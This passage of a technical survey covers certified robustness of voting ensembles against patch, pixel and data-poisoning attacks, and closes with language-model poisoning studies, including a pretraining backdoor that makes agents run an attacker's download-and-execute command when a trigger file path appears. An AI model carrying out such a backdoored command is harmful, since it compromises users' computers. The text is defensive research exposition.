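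If the base classifier may vote for several classes at once, changing a band that voted for both the winner and the rival can reduce the winner's lead by at most 1. The prediction is safe if, for every window and every rival, the winner's lead is greater than the total possible reduction. If the winner would win a tie, a lead equal to that total is enough.

With 5 × 5 patches and bands four columns wide on CIFAR-10, a patch affects 8 of the 32 bands. Suppose 23 bands vote for "cat" and 9 for "dog", and no 8 neighbouring bands contain more than 6 votes for "cat". The lead of 14 fails the count rule, which requires at least 16. But the worst patch can turn only 6 "cat" votes into "dog" votes, because the other 2 bands it affects already vote for "dog". "Cat" still wins by 17 votes to 15, so the position check certifies the image.

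This arrangement of votes is rather unusual. Eight neighbouring bands contain 5.75 "cat" votes on average, so a maximum of 6 means that the nine "dog" votes are spread almost evenly across the image. If the "dog" votes are all adjacent, perhaps because those bands contain only background, some windows contain 8 "cat" votes. A patch there could make "cat" lose 15 to 17, so the position check gives the same answer as the count rule. The condition is easier to meet if "cat" wins ties, as it does against "dog" in CIFAR-10's numbering. Each window then needs only one "dog" vote, since changing the other seven votes would produce a 16 to 16 tie.

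On MNIST the gain is probably small. The digit is in the middle of the image, so the bands that vote for the right class tend to be neighbours, and a patch in the middle can affect a whole window of them. For photographs the gain depends on how the errors are distributed. The check adds little computation because it reuses the votes instead of running the network again. Levine and Feizi note that PatchGuard later provided a tighter certificate than theirs.

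The drawback is that the position check covers only a single patch, whereas the count rule covers any eight affected bands.

This kind of check is impractical for randomized ablation because there are about 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose eight pixels on MNIST, and a sample of 10,000 views gives little information about most of them. The check would not help with disjoint partitions of the training data, since an attacker can reach any combination of partitions and will choose ones that voted for the winning class. Finite Aggregation does benefit from knowing the votes, because its base classifiers share data in a fixed pattern and a poisoned sample therefore reaches a particular group of them.

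### Does one change really flip a base classifier?

Levine and Feizi compared their MNIST classifier's certificates with its resistance to the Pointwise attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs. They kept the best of ten attempts on each of 275 images. The median certificate was 8 pixels, but the median attack changed 31. The same attack needed a median of 9 pixels against an unprotected network and 22 against the best earlier defence.

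The smallest successful attack on the median image is therefore between 9 and 31 pixels. Counting the votes differently could not close most of this range. With 45 visible pixels, an attacker who changes 12 pixels affects 51% of the views, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 11 pixels. An attacker who changes 31 pixels affects about 85% of the views. If the base classifier changed its answer every time it received an altered pixel, a much smaller attack would have been enough, so many of its votes must have stayed the same despite some altered pixels.

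A weak attack may also explain some of the gap. The Pointwise attack does not use the network's gradients, and Levine and Feizi did not try an attack designed for their classifier. Such an attack would have to work around the voting, which turns the network's scores into single labels and so removes the gradients. A stronger attack might well succeed with fewer than 31 pixels. But Levine and Feizi counted an abstention as a success for the attacker, and their adversarial images were on the boundary between two classes, so forcing a definite wrong answer would take more pixels.

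Guaranteeing this extra robustness requires a white-box certificate, which uses knowledge of how each base classifier responds to changes. In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues developed one, called EnsembleCert, for ensembles trained on disjoint partitions, against attackers who flip training labels. For each partition, EnsembleCert first computes how many labels an attacker would have to flip to make the base classifier trained on it vote for each other class. It then calculates the smallest total number of flips that would change the result of the vote.

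Suppose ten base classifiers cast seven votes for class A, two for B and one for C, and A wins ties. Counting votes alone gives a certificate of two flips, because three flips could turn three A votes into B votes and make B win. Now suppose each A voter needs 20 flips to vote for B but only 8 to vote for C, and no other vote can be changed with fewer than 20. Converting three A voters to B would take 60 flips, while converting four to C would take 32 and give C five votes to A's three. The certificate is therefore 31 flips. EnsembleCert has to check every class, not just the runner-up, because the attack that needs the fewest flips can favour a class that started with fewer votes, as C did here.

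With many base classifiers and classes, there are too many combinations of changed votes to try them all. Mohgaonkar and colleagues first simplify the problem by calculating, for each rival class, only how many flips it needs to overtake the original winner. They ignore whether a third class ends up ahead of both. This does not affect the final certificate, because in that case the same flips have already changed the prediction, and the calculation for the third class gives an attack that needs no more flips.

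The remaining problem is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items with different weights and values. The attacker wants to close the gap with as few flips as possible and can make at most one change to each partition's vote. If a partition votes for the winner, changing its vote to the rival closes the gap by two, while changing it to whichever class takes the fewest flips closes the gap by one. If a partition votes for a third class, changing its vote to the rival also closes the gap by one. A standard algorithm finds the exact answer in time that grows with the square of the number of partitions.

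### Counting the flips in a wide network

Calculating how many label flips an ordinary neural network can withstand is hard, because changing a label changes the whole course of training. ScaLabelCert, the method Mohgaonkar and colleagues use for this step, relies on the fact that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to a simpler procedure called a kernel method. A kernel measures the similarity between two images. The neural tangent kernel used here measures how similarly the network's output on the two images would respond to small changes in its weights.

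With suitable settings, the prediction for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights do not depend on the labels. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the score is

*score* = Σ *yᵢQᵢ*,

where *yᵢ* is the label of training image *i* and *Qᵢ* is its weight for this test image. The sign of the score determines the class. Suppose five training images contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, for a score of 10. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so flipping the first one reduces the score by 8, to 2. Flipping the second as well reduces it to −4 and changes the prediction. The cheapest attack always flips the largest contributions first, so sorting them is enough to find the exact minimum number of flips.

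In kernel regression, which corresponds to a network trained to minimise squared error, the weights don't depend on the labels. In a support vector machine (SVM), another kernel method, they normally do, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that this dependence disappears if the penalty for misclassified training images is small enough. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed competitive with such a small penalty.

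With more than two classes, the exact number of flips that would make a base classifier vote for a particular class is too hard to compute, so ScaLabelCert calculates a lower and an upper bound on it. The lower bound is enough for a valid certificate. In the experiments, the two bounds led to almost the same certificates for the ensemble, so using the lower bound loosened them only slightly.

The table shows results for kernel regression with strong regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits its training labels. The last column gives half the number of partitions, which is the most flips that any certificate based only on counting votes could cover.

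| Dataset | Partitions | Median certificate with EnsembleCert | Limit for counting votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 flips | 5 flips |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 flips | 500 flips |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 flips | 6 flips |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 flips | 600 flips |

With ten partitions, each base classifier learns from 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels and one false label has little effect, so assuming that a single flipped label controls a vote is extremely pessimistic. With 1,000 partitions, each base classifier has about 50 labels and a single flip often changes its vote, so the white-box certificate is no better than counting votes. EnsembleCert therefore certifies more flips with a hundredth of the networks.

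These medians are not comparable with the median of 392 flips that Levine and Feizi reported on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used different base classifiers and calculated the median only over correctly classified images, whereas Levine and Feizi included misclassified images and counted them as having no robustness.

The advantage of few partitions also depends on robust base classifiers. With weak regularisation on CIFAR-10, a few flips could change a base classifier even when its partition was large. White-box knowledge then added little, and the median certificate grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions, as the original method would suggest. The SVM was between these extremes, and its median certificate on CIFAR-10 stayed roughly the same until there were so many partitions that EnsembleCert was no better than counting votes.

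### When a single model does better than its ensemble

ScaLabelCert can also certify a single model trained on all the data. On handwritten 1s and 7s, one kernel regression model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble of such models, which used ten partitions, had fallen to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single SVM could still certify some images against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. A vote among 1,000 partitions can never certify against more than 500 flips if it relies on counting votes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the same pattern with a linear classifier that they certified by randomized smoothing of the labels, so the pattern is not limited to wide networks.

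Partitioning the training set could improve or reduce a given model's robustness. For kernel methods, it could plausibly reduce it. These models can be understood as a weighted vote among the training images, in which each label makes a limited contribution to the score. Partitioning splits this vote into many smaller ones and keeps only the winner of each. A partition that strongly favours "cat" then counts the same as one that barely does, so the attacker can concentrate on the partitions with narrow margins.

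Partitioning is still needed for ordinary deep learning. The single-model certificates cover only flipped labels and assume that the images and the features extracted from them are clean. They are also exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has *w* units, its output differs from the kernel method's by an amount that, with high probability, shrinks roughly as ln *w*/√*w*, so a certificate for a real network is an approximation that improves with width. The original vote-counting certificate may be pessimistic, but it is valid for a network of any width that trains deterministically.

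EnsembleCert can work with networks of finite width if another method certifies them. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this with a linear layer trained on fixed CIFAR-10 features. They used an existing method that calculates a range for each weight, covering the effect of any permitted set of label flips on training. They increased the number of flips until the method could no longer guarantee the prediction, and used that number for every rival class. The ensemble certificates were substantially better than those from counting votes. But the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful, especially with more than two classes, and the repeated calculations took so much computation that the experiment used only a few partitions.

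Certifying with EnsembleCert also takes longer than counting votes. With SVMs as base classifiers, it took about 5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for 50 partitions and nearly 2 minutes for 500.

### One poisoned training set for every test image

Certified accuracy under poisoning is usually calculated as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned training set for each test image. Because the attacker has to choose a single training set for all of them, this overestimates how many predictions the attacker could change in total.

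Certifying each prediction separately can underestimate how many will survive the same poisoning attack. Suppose six base classifiers, trained on disjoint partitions, vote on two test images, and the right class wins ties. On the first image, classifiers 1, 2 and 3 vote for the right class, two others vote for one rival, and the last votes for a third class. On the second image, classifiers 4, 5 and 6 vote for the right class, and the other votes again split two to one. One poisoned sample could change either prediction by switching a vote from the right class to the rival with two votes, so neither prediction can be certified separately. But the sample must be in partition 1, 2 or 3 to change the first prediction, and in 4, 5 or 6 to change the second. A single sample can't do both, so at least one prediction is safe. A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions survive together.

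*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) presented the first collective certificate, for networks that label many nodes of the same graph. It uses the fact that a change to a graph affects only nearby predictions, so an attacker cannot attack every node with the same few changes. On Citeseer, a citation graph, it raised the average number of feature changes that could be certified from 7 to 351, using the same certificates for the individual nodes.

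*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) points out that combining individual certificates may give the same result as the simple total if each certificate specifies only a maximum attack size. Suppose three predictions have certificates of 2, 4 and 6 changes. An attack with five changes exceeds the first two certificates, and the certificates don't rule out both predictions changing. A better guarantee requires knowing which changes threaten which predictions. In the example with six base classifiers, the list of each classifier's vote provides that information.

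For ensembles trained on subsets of the data, Chen and colleagues use this list to calculate the largest number of predictions that an attacker could change. They solve an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each training sample, indicating whether the attacker alters it. The altered samples determine which base classifiers the attacker controls, and these can vote for any class on any test image. The result is tight if the defender knows only the contents of the subsets and the votes. For a single test image, the same calculation gives the best possible individual certificate.

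Finding the exact answer can take time that grows exponentially with the number of test images. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the test set into small groups, solve the problem for each group and add up the results. The total is still a valid guarantee, but it is more pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can use a different training set for each group. Larger groups give better guarantees but take longer, while groups of one image give the usual certified accuracy.

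They also show that no prediction can be guaranteed once the attacker can alter enough samples to control more than half of the base classifiers. For the 50 random subsets of CIFAR-10 discussed earlier, five well-chosen images are enough. Hash bagging, the alternative they propose, assigns samples to subsets by hashing, so that no sample has much more influence than another. With 50,000 images and subsets of about 1,000, one hash function produces 50 disjoint subsets, just as in Deep Partition Aggregation. A defender who wants 100 base classifiers can use a second hash function to divide the same images into another 50 subsets. Each image then appears in exactly two of the 100 subsets, so an attacker must insert at least 26 images to control more than half of the base classifiers.

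The gain from collective certificates is probably smaller for poisoning than for graphs. A change to a graph affects only the neighbourhood of that change, but a base classifier trained on poisoned data may change its vote on every test image. A collective certificate does not help a user who cares about one particular prediction, for example because an attacker wants a single face or road sign misclassified, so that user needs the individual certificate. The individual certificate is also the right one for patch attacks if the attacker can design a new patch for each image.

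### Why long texts are difficult

Randomized ablation also works for text, where it hides tokens instead of pixels. The team that certified detectors of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied bagging), hides each token independently with probability *β*. If the attacker changes *d* tokens, a view hides all of them with probability *β*^*d*, so the affected share is 1 − *β*^*d*. If the detector's average score over all the views of the original request is *p*, its average score after the attack is at least

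*p* − (1 − *β*^*d*).

The request is certified if this is still above the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm.

As with images, the bound is tight if *p* is all we know. Chen and colleagues prove this by treating it as another knapsack problem. Each possible view has one probability of arising from the original text and another of arising from the attacked text. The worst detector gives high scores first to views that are likely to arise from the original but unlikely to arise from the attacked version, until its score on the original reaches *p*. It then does exactly as badly on the attacked text as the bound allows. A detector that can answer only yes or no cannot give a view a partial score, so the bound may improve slightly in that case. Chen and colleagues did not use this refinement in their experiments.

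The certificates are small. When Chen and colleagues replaced random tokens instead of hiding them, a detector based on GPT-4o certified an average of 2.02 changed tokens on a standard set of harmful requests. When the attacker could change tokens only in a region at the end of the request, a detector based on Llama-3-8B averaged 6.41. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the results for patches, where knowing the location or shape of the attack makes larger certificates possible.

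Long texts are a problem because the number of tokens an attacker can change often grows in proportion to the length of the text. If that number were fixed, a longer text would help the defender, because the formula for *D* does not depend on length and hiding the same percentage of tokens would leave more of them visible. The next table assumes that the attacker can change 5% of the tokens and that the defender wants to keep the affected share of views below one half.

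| Length of text | Tokens the attacker can change | Tokens a view can show, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | about 13 |
| 1,000 | 50 | about 14 |
| 10,000 | 500 | about 14 |

The detector can use only about 14 tokens at a time, however long the text is. That may be enough to recognise the subject of a short message, but in a long document those tokens will usually include almost none of a harmful sentence. The bound is already tight, so another formula based on the same average score cannot solve this problem.

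A larger guarantee for long texts therefore requires information about the specific model. Chen and colleagues suggest using a proven limit on how much the model's output can change when its input changes slightly. They expect such information to matter even more for certifying text generated by a language model, because their tight bound may be too weak to be practical there.

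## How much robustness can the construction give, and what does it cost?

Vote counting works with any base classifier, but even with a perfect one, it cannot certify a prediction against an attack that can affect more than half of the views. If the attack can affect exactly half, a unanimous prediction is safe only if the winning class would also win a tie. White-box certificates establish some of the robustness that vote counting cannot, but they work only with certain base classifiers.

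### The ceiling for each kind of view

A unanimous vote of *k* partitions certifies a prediction against *k*/2 insertions or removals of training samples, rounded down. With 50 partitions this is 25, or 24 if the rival class would win a tie. Altering a sample counts as one removal and one insertion, so the maximum is 12 altered samples. If the training set has *N* samples and each partition has *n*, there are *N*/*n* partitions and the maximum is *N*/(2*n*) insertions or removals.

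For scattered pixels, the maximum certificate is the largest number of changed pixels that affects less than half of the views. It is roughly 0.69 times the number of pixels in the image, divided by the number in each view. At the best setting for each dataset, the maximum is 11 pixels on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 34 on ImageNet. The median certificate among correctly labelled ImageNet images was 33 pixels, so at least half of those images were within one pixel of the maximum.

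Levine and Feizi's column smoothing can certify a prediction only if the patch affects at most half of the *w* bands. A patch *m* pixels wide affects *m* + *s* − 1 bands of width *s*, so the largest patch width that can be certified is *w*/2 − *s* + 1. This is 13 pixels for four-column bands on CIFAR-10, or 12 if the winner would lose a tie, and 94 pixels for 19-column bands on images 224 pixels wide. This limit probably explains why column smoothing certified nothing against 96 × 96 patches in the PatchCleanser experiments.

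### Why a higher ceiling costs accuracy

The defender can raise the ceiling only by making the views smaller, which gives the base classifier less information. The next table compares the ceiling on MNIST with the median certificate that randomized ablation achieved.

| Visible pixels, of 784 | Ceiling, in changed pixels | Median certificate achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | None |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
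| 20 | 26 | 3 |
| 30 | 17 | 7 |
| 45 | 11 | 8 |
| 60 | 8 | 7 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 |

With 60 or more visible pixels, the median is only one pixel below the ceiling, so a better base classifier would hardly help. With 20, the median is far below the ceiling because the base classifier makes too many mistakes. A network that could classify digits reliably from 20 pixels would more than double the best median in the table. The same pattern appears with partitioning on CIFAR-10, where the ceiling rises from 25 changes with 50 partitions to 125 with 250, while the median certificate falls from 9 to 5.

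Patches are different because the ceiling depends mostly on the width of the patch. Narrowing the bands on CIFAR-10 from four columns to one raises the ceiling only from 13 pixels to 16, half the width of the image, and no column defence of this kind can certify against a wider patch.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Against attacks on scattered pixels or training data, the achievable robustness therefore depends on how little information the classifier needs to answer correctly. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that a similar limit applies to every poisoning defence, including those that don't use voting.

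The conjecture concerns a single test input and its most likely label. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean training samples from which some learner can predict that label with a fixed probability, such as 90%. A learner is a whole training procedure, including any defence. The conjecture is that, for a training set of *N* samples, an attacker can reduce any learner to random guessing on this input by inserting and removing, on average, at most a constant times *N*/*n* samples. If a prediction takes 100 clean samples to learn and the training set has 50,000, the attacker would need to insert and remove, on average, at most that constant times 500 samples.

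The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their training data, because a program that always answers "cat" classifies every cat correctly and can't be affected by poisoning. *n* can also differ between inputs, since a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8.

The intuition is that if one sample in *n* is poisoned, a random set of *n* samples contains one poisoned sample on average. If a learner needs *n* samples, its training set therefore may not be clean.

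Wang and colleagues proved that the numbers match in two simple tasks. In the first, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into *k* groups and only has to learn which label belongs to which group. This requires on the order of *k* clean samples, and poisoning a share of about 1/*k* defeats any learner. For example, with ten classes of 5,000 images each, an attacker could swap the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, which takes 5,000 label flips, or a tenth of the training set. Both groups would then have 2,500 labels of each kind, so nobody could tell from the labels which group was which. In the second task, *m* inputs have unrelated labels that the learner can only memorise, and the same results hold with *m* in place of *k*.

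Their more general argument compares two possible data distributions that call for different answers on the test input. Suppose the total variation distance between them is *δ*. A learner needs at least about 1/*δ* samples to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. An attacker can make a training set of *N* samples from one look exactly like a training set from the other by poisoning an average of *δN* samples. If *δ* is 1%, the learner needs at least about 100 samples, and the attacker must poison an average of 500 out of 50,000.

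Wang and colleagues use this argument for a third task, in which each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points. The argument does not fully prove the conjecture for this task, although they present it as a proof. It shows that the learner needs *at least* about 1/*δ* samples per class, but the conjecture also requires that about this many are enough. When two clouds are almost equally far from the test input, the learner generally needs many more. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the matching and memorising tasks as rigorously proved.

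If the conjecture is true, partitioning is optimal up to a constant factor. Suppose the defender has the most data-efficient learner and gives each base classifier *n* samples, which produces *N*/*n* votes. If the right class leads by 40% of the votes, the certificate covers about 0.2 × *N*/*n* changes, while no other defence could tolerate more than a constant times *N*/*n*. The constants may differ a lot, so a defence several times stronger could still exist.

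A defender can therefore get larger certificates by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with AutoAugment, a set of rules for distorting and recolouring training images. Their base classifiers kept about the same accuracy with half of the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on German road signs. This let them use more partitions, and at a similar certified accuracy, the tolerated attack size roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on road signs. They attribute the gain to the augmentation, but they also used smaller batches and trained for three to five times as many passes through the data, so some of it may come from the longer training.

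Wang and colleagues also tested the reverse prediction, that a defence much stronger than partitioning must contain a more data-efficient learner. A nearest-neighbour defence had tolerated far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. It compared images by the directions of their edges instead of learning features from scratch. When Wang and colleagues gave the base classifiers the same edge features and let them abstain if no training image was close enough, partitioning became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence.

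### What theory has proved about average error

Other work proves limits on the average error instead of the robustness of one prediction. These limits use the VC dimension *d*, which measures the flexibility of a set of candidate classifiers by the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way. The attacker sees the test input before choosing which training samples to alter.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) covers the case where some candidate makes no errors on clean data. If the attacker can alter a share *η* of the training set, a learner that partitions the data and takes a vote keeps its error below a constant times *ηd*. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, so partitioning is provably optimal in this setting up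 to that factor.

When no candidate is perfect, for example because some labels are noisy, the attacker can do more damage. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best achievable increase in error is then about √(*dη*), ignoring logarithmic factors. With *d* = 10 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, *dη* is 1% and √(*dη*) is 10%. Reaching this rate requires a learner that makes random choices, because an attacker can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% on some distributions. This is consistent with the certificates of Deep Partition Aggregation, which is deterministic, because the correct label is almost random under those distributions and few votes would have a large enough lead to certify.

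### Does partitioning waste robustness?

Noisy labels also show where the conjecture fails. Suppose a learner has a record of 165,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, and has to work out which side is more likely. The majority of 165 tosses gives the right answer about 90% of the time, so *n* is about 165 and *N*/*n* is about 1,000.

If we split the record into 1,000 partitions, about 900 vote for heads and 100 for tails, and vote counting certifies about 400 altered tosses. An attacker would actually need to alter about 2,000, since it takes several altered tosses to flip even a partition with a narrow majority. If we instead count all the tosses together, heads leads by about 16,500, so the attacker has to alter about 8,250. Partitioning loses most of the robustness of the full count because a partition with 84 heads counts as much as one with 100.

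The full count tolerates about eight times *N*/*n* changes here, and the multiple grows as the coin gets closer to fair, reaching about 80 for a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time. This means no single constant covers all noisy tasks. The conjecture is therefore false if it is meant to include them, and partitioning is not always close to optimal.

The same loss may explain why Mohgaonkar and colleagues sometimes certified more label flips with fewer partitions, or with none. Their results contradict the assumption that a defender always needs many partitions to get strong guarantees. Their CIFAR-10 results do not contradict the conjecture, because the difference between ten partitions and 1,000 was well within a constant factor. Even their largest certificates are far below the 5,000 flips that would make two classes indistinguishable. The conjecture also concerns an attacker who can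 insert and remove samples, while theirs can change only labels.

### What partitioning costs in practice

Although the construction trains many networks, each one uses only its own partition, so one pass through all the partitions involves the same number of images as one pass for a single network. Wang and Feizi reduced the computation further in their 2023 study of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. Computation in most networks grows with the square of layer width, so they divided the width by the square root of the number of partitions. With 16 partitions, each network is a quarter as wide and should need about a sixteenth of the computation per image, so running all 16 would take no more computation than running the original.

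The table shows measurements made on one graphics card. The ceilings follow from the number of partitions, assuming that the winning class would also win a tie.

| Partitions | Ceiling, in changes | Total training time | Time to label 50,000 images | Accuracy of one base classifier | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 s | 32.9% | 35.9% |
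| 4 | 2 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 s | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 s | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| 9 | 4 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 s | 15.4% | 23.6% |
| 16 | 8 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s | 10.9% | 18.3% |

Training took less computation than for a single network, but labelling with 16 partitions took almost six times as long. The scaling rule works less well for narrow networks, where the final layer, with its 1,000 classes, takes up a larger share of the computation.

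The loss of accuracy is a much bigger problem. Using three partitions lowers accuracy by almost 17 percentage points and can protect against at most one inserted image out of 1.28 million. Little of this loss comes from the narrower networks, since a single network as narrow as those used with four partitions still reached 50.7% accuracy when trained on all the data.

Partitioning reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. If an answer counts as correct when the right class is among the top 100 of the 1,000, accuracy falls only from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 partitions. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest estimating the number of partitions a task allows by dividing the size of the training set by the number of samples a base classifier needs to come close to the target accuracy. This ratio is the *N*/*n* of the conjecture. A defender can estimate it with little compute by training one network on a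 small part of the data before training a whole ensemble.

The estimate assumes that voting cannot make up for inaccurate base classifiers. This was roughly true on ImageNet, but not on MNIST, where base classifiers that were right only half the time still produced an accurate vote. The estimate may therefore be too pessimistic when errors are spread over many classes.

Partitioning also gave some protection beyond its certificates. Wang and Feizi put a black square on some training images, relabelled them as one target class, and measured how often the same square made the classifier choose that class. With a 16 × 16 square on 32 images, the attack succeeded on 70.3% of test images against a single network and 22.5% against 16 partitions, although the certificates could cover at most eight changes. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded more than 97% of the time against both.

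A single black pixel was harder for the networks to learn. With 1,281 poisoned images, this attack succeeded 67.4% of the time against one network and 0.35% of the time when the training set was split into 16 partitions. The share of poisoned images in each partition was about the same as in the full training set, so the protection must come from each partition having fewer of them. Wang and Feizi call this "poisoning overfitting", because a network that sees only a few poisoned images may memorise them without learning to respond to the trigger in other images. The attack placed its poison at random, and an attacker who knew about the partitions might do better.

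### Attacks outside the guarantee

A vote-counting certificate gives no guarantee against an attack that reaches every view, even if the attack is very weak. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by one level out of 255 would probably not change any votes, but it alters every view, so the proof has to treat every vote as lost. A real sticker can cause a similar problem if it casts a shadow or reflects light well outside its square.

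Certifying against several patches is harder than against one, but sometimes possible. On CIFAR-10, with bands four columns wide, two 5 × 5 patches can affect 16 of the 32 bands, so a prediction is certified only if all 32 bands vote for it and a tie would be broken in its favour. Most images with a certificate against one patch therefore have none against two. The defender can use the same votes to check for two smaller patches, but must require a lead of 4(*m* + *s* − 1) instead of 2(*m* + *s* − 1). For two 2 × 2 patches, this is 20 votes. If one patch is directly above the other, both affect the same bands, so the second doesn't help the attacker.

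Defences against poisoned training data are vulnerable through anything the base classifiers share, such as the features used to obtain the largest label-flip certificates on CIFAR-10. If a defender builds on a pretrained network and an attacker can poison that network's training data, there is no guarantee, even with a thousand partitions.

### Certified sizes and attacks on language models

The median certificate on CIFAR-10 covers nine changes, or 0.018% of the training images. Souly and colleagues poisoned a language model of 13 billion parameters with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training data. Their attack used almost 28 times as many samples as the certificate covers, although those samples were a share of the data about a hundred times smaller.

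The number of poisoned examples is the fairer comparison, because it determines both the certificate and, in these experiments, the attack's success. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models to refuse harmful requests and poisoned some of the examples, they also found that the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

To certify against 250 inserted documents, a defender needs at least 500 partitions, even if the vote is unanimous. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so each partition would contain 520 million tokens. At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, this is enough to train a model of 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. Partitioning the pretraining data of a large language model is therefore unrealistic with current methods.

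Fine-tuning is more promising, since each base model is already trained on the language and needs only a few examples. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools into 500 partitions of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The median certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, which is nearly the maximum possible with 500 partitions. It guarantees that an attacker who makes fewer changes cannot make the ensemble produce a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

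The 500 models probably agree so closely largely because they share a pretrained model. They can still agree on a wrong prediction, and some wrong predictions may have equally large certificates. Running the models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

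Ordinary text is harder to certify than a tool call because an answer can begin in many acceptable ways. Ghitu and Wicker also tested three models on a dataset of human preferences between answers, split into 20 partitions, for which the ceiling is ten changes. Against nine changes, the plain vote certified the first token of the answer for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off raised this range to 42–62%. Even with the run-off, the certified part of an answer averaged about eight tokens against one change and about one token against nine.

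As on ImageNet, the ensembles resisted much larger attacks than their certificates covered. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make a model mention a particular company or person, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% against the ensembles.

The median certificate of 249 changes in the tool-calling experiment covers only the fine-tuning data. It therefore does not apply to the main attack of Souly and colleagues, which used a similar number of documents, 250, but put them in the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic training afterwards. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn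 the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poison was ordinary-looking text, such as notes on software changes, stating that file paths containing a certain company's name call for a particular command. That command downloads and runs a program the attacker controls.

When such a path appeared in a request, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they performed about as well as clean models on normal tasks.

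This attack used about half a million poisoned documents, far more than that of Souly and colleagues. With only 2,500 and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of requests in a single training run. But splitting the fine-tuning data among 500 copies of a poisoned model would give no guarantee even against this weak backdoor, because all the copies would start with it. Since nobody can be sure that pretraining data are clean, Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can do and checking its commands before they run.
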